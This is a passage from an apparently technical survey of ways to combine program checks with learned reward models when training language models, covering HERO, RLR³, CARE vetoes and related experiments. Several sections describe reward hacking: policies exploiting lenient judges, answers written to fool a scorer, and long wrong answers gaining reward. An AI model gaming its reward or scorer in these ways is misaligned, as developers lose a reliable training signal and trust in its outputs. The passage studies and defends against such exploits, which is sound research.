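| Reward model with human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness reward model and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The method's F1 score was 1.3 points higher than the helpfulness model's, which is a small lead compared with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8, and the evaluators were members of the research team. The effect was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where the share of safe answers rose from 69% to 96%. Those percentages are based on the method's own propositions, but two independent safety classifiers also found large improvements.

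Removing the reward model's score on the safety prompts slightly increased needless refusals, so both parts of the sum were useful. Mu and colleagues also added the rules to a reward model that favoured refusing, which reduced needless refusals by 16%.

### Ranking within verdicts in HERO

HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, gives the check more authority than a sum does. It divides the answers to a prompt into those the checker accepts and those it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores to a value $s$ from 0 to 1, and the reward is

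$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the check rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the check accepts it} \end{cases}$$

As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, every accepted answer gets a higher reward than every rejected one. When all answers get the same verdict, the check alone provides no training signal, but the reward model still can.

After a round of fine-tuning, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. They tested it on four benchmarks whose answers a program can check easily and two whose answers a program can't. A GPT-4o judge graded the answers to those two.

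| Training problems | Test answers | Reward model alone | Check alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Both | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Both | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

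HERO beat both of its parts in every row. Its gain over the better part was smallest, at 1.7 and 2.3 points, when the training problems were hard to check, probably because the checker rejects many correct answers to such problems. When a group contains both accepted and rejected answers, HERO places these correct answers below every accepted one, so the checker's mistakes carry over into HERO's rewards.

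The method also multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a weight from 0.5 to 2, which is higher when the reward model's scores vary more. This weight cancels out if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, but Tao and colleagues report gains of 1.2 and 3.8 points from it. They may have applied the weight after computing the advantages, as their name for the step suggests. The gains could also be due to chance, since the larger one amounts to about ten answers on a test of 250 problems.

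For the same reason, a small $\alpha$ or $\beta$ limits the reward model's influence only in groups where the check accepts some answers and rejects others. When the check rejects every answer, GRPO rescales the scores to the same spread whatever $\alpha$ is, and training reinforces the wrong answer that the reward model scores highest.

### Routing each criterion to a program or a judge

A program can check only parts of some answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* presents RLR³, a method for questions about images, which decides separately how to score each criterion. If a criterion concerns a specific value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the target. A judge scores criteria that require understanding language.

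The extractor isn't given the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the answer. Neither model is given the image, because a model that had it might solve the problem itself and give credit for something the answer doesn't contain. A test of these precautions used 1,000 deliberately faulty answers of four kinds. The table shows how often the system gave false credit for two of those kinds.

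| Set-up | Answer states no final result | Answer written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Scorer sees the image | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Scorer sees the targets | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 15.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary answers, all four set-ups were 94.6% to 95.3% accurate, so a developer who tested only those answers would have seen no benefit from the program check.

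RLR³ also has a gate that gives an answer no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Before applying the gate, the method stretches each criterion's scores within the group, because partial scores often lie close together. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Stretching can make the gate too strict. An answer that scores 0.91 on two essential criteria gets no reward if another answer scores higher on each, because it then counts as only partly meeting both.

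The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of three datasets, using either RLR³ or a verifiable reward for the final answer. After training on the first dataset, the model averaged 77.7 over 15 benchmarks with RLR³ and 76.4 with the verifiable reward. The averages were 78.1 and 76.4 for the second dataset, and 78.2 and 77.4 for the third. Before this training, the model scored 73.5. Each trained model's score comes from the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, which inflates the scores for both methods. The two rewards also differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra criteria, the routing or the gate produced the gain.

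A developer can also send whole prompts to different rewards. In *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a model to turn business questions into database queries, and to ask for clarification or decline when a question is ambiguous or unanswerable. They reward queries for their structure and for the results of running them, and use embedding similarity to score the clarifications and refusals. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the rewards for the two kinds of prompt can be on different scales.

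### Vetoes against known exploits

A veto can also target a way of cheating. *CARE* (2026) adds "resist" criteria to a rubric during training, each describing an exploit that answers must avoid. The reward is the ordinary rubric score multiplied by the yes-or-no verdicts on these criteria, so a single violation reduces it to zero. Under a weighted sum, an answer that praises itself might gain 0.1 from a lenient judge, but with a veto on self-praise its whole reward would be zero. *CARE* cites similar vetoes in earlier rubric training, including the Rubicon system (Huang and colleagues, 2025).

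Such a veto is only as reliable as the judge that applies it. If a rubric has five vetoes and the judge wrongly applies each one to 5% of good answers, independently of the others, about 23% of good answers receive no reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a milder option: grouping the criteria that must all hold and scoring each group as one item. In the sprained-ankle rubric, a developer could group naming an X-ray sign with avoiding heat, for a combined weight of 1.9 out of 2.9. An answer that omits only the X-ray sign would then score 0.34 instead of 0.66. An answer that meets both essential criteria but omits the ice and the recovery time would still score 0.66, so the two answers would no longer tie.

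### Whether a second score blocks exploits or adds them

Adding a second score can protect a policy from errors in the first. In the literary translation experiment by Lin and colleagues, training with the learned reward alone made results worse, but training with the learned reward plus a little BLEU made them better.

Adding a second score can also give the model a new way to exploit the reward. When Tan and colleagues added a length score to the correctness check and standardised it over the whole group, wrong answers could gain reward by being long, and accuracy collapsed to 1.7%. Limiting the length score to correct answers prevented the collapse, but final accuracy was still lower than with the correctness check alone.

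Adding a second score sometimes does not clearly improve the trained policy, as when Chang and colleagues averaged BLEU with a reward model or Pappone and colleagues added ROUGE-L to an embedding reward.

PAPO and HERO conflict on how to treat wrong answers. PAPO ignores the learned score for them, on the grounds that this is where the exploit begins. In HERO, most of the benefit came from ranking the rejected answers. Ranking only these raised scores from 59.4 to 61.4 on easily checked tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on the others.

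Differences in the scorers and training runs could explain why the two results differ. Tao and colleagues used a reward model built for mathematics and only 2,000 problems, and some of their rejected answers were probably correct. Tan and colleagues used a prompted judge and ten times as many problems, so the policy had more opportunity to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Nobody has tested both treatments of wrong answers with the same scorer. A longer HERO run would show whether rewarding the most convincing wrong answers eventually does harm.

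### Choosing a combination

Only some of these combinations have faced both of their parts in a training experiment.

| Combination | Compared with the rule-based part alone | Compared with the learned part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with fitted weights (Mu and colleagues) | Slightly fewer needless refusals | F1 of 97.1 against 95.8 |
| Product (Tan and colleagues) | 46.7% against 46.3% | Avoids the collapse to 2.4% |
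| Separate standardisation among correct answers (PAPO) | 51.3% against 46.3% | Avoids the collapse to 2.4% |
| Ranking within verdicts (HERO, first row of its results) | 62.0 against 58.3 | 62.0 against 56.4 |
| Routing with a gate (RLR³, second dataset) | 78.1 against 76.4 | No training run reported |

Except for the safety experiment, all of these tests used questions with known answers. There is much less evidence on combined rewards for essays or advice, where a program can check only a small part of the answer.

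Developers should enforce a hard requirement, such as a correct dose, with a gate, preferably one that a program applies. If only a judge can check the requirement, the developer should first measure how often the judge rejects good answers. A gate provides no training signal when every answer in the group fails. Ranking answers that received the same verdict preserves a signal in that case, but may reinforce a convincing mistake.

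A weighted sum suits preferences such as a friendly tone, because a good answer can reasonably make up for a slightly stiff tone. Fitting the weights to ranked examples is safer than guessing them. Standardising each score separately helps when the scores are reliable but have different scales.

Yang and colleagues point out in their paper on dropping rubric criteria that GDPO is meant to preserve distinctions between answers, not to prevent reward hacking. With a noisy score, it can make reward hacking worse. Such a score is best used only on answers that have already passed the check, and even then GRPO will enlarge a meaningless difference in the score when the answers' other rewards are equal. Rounding the score to a few levels removes many of these differences. For example, similarities of 0.61 and 0.63 would both become 0.6, and a group that differed in nothing else would produce no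 update.
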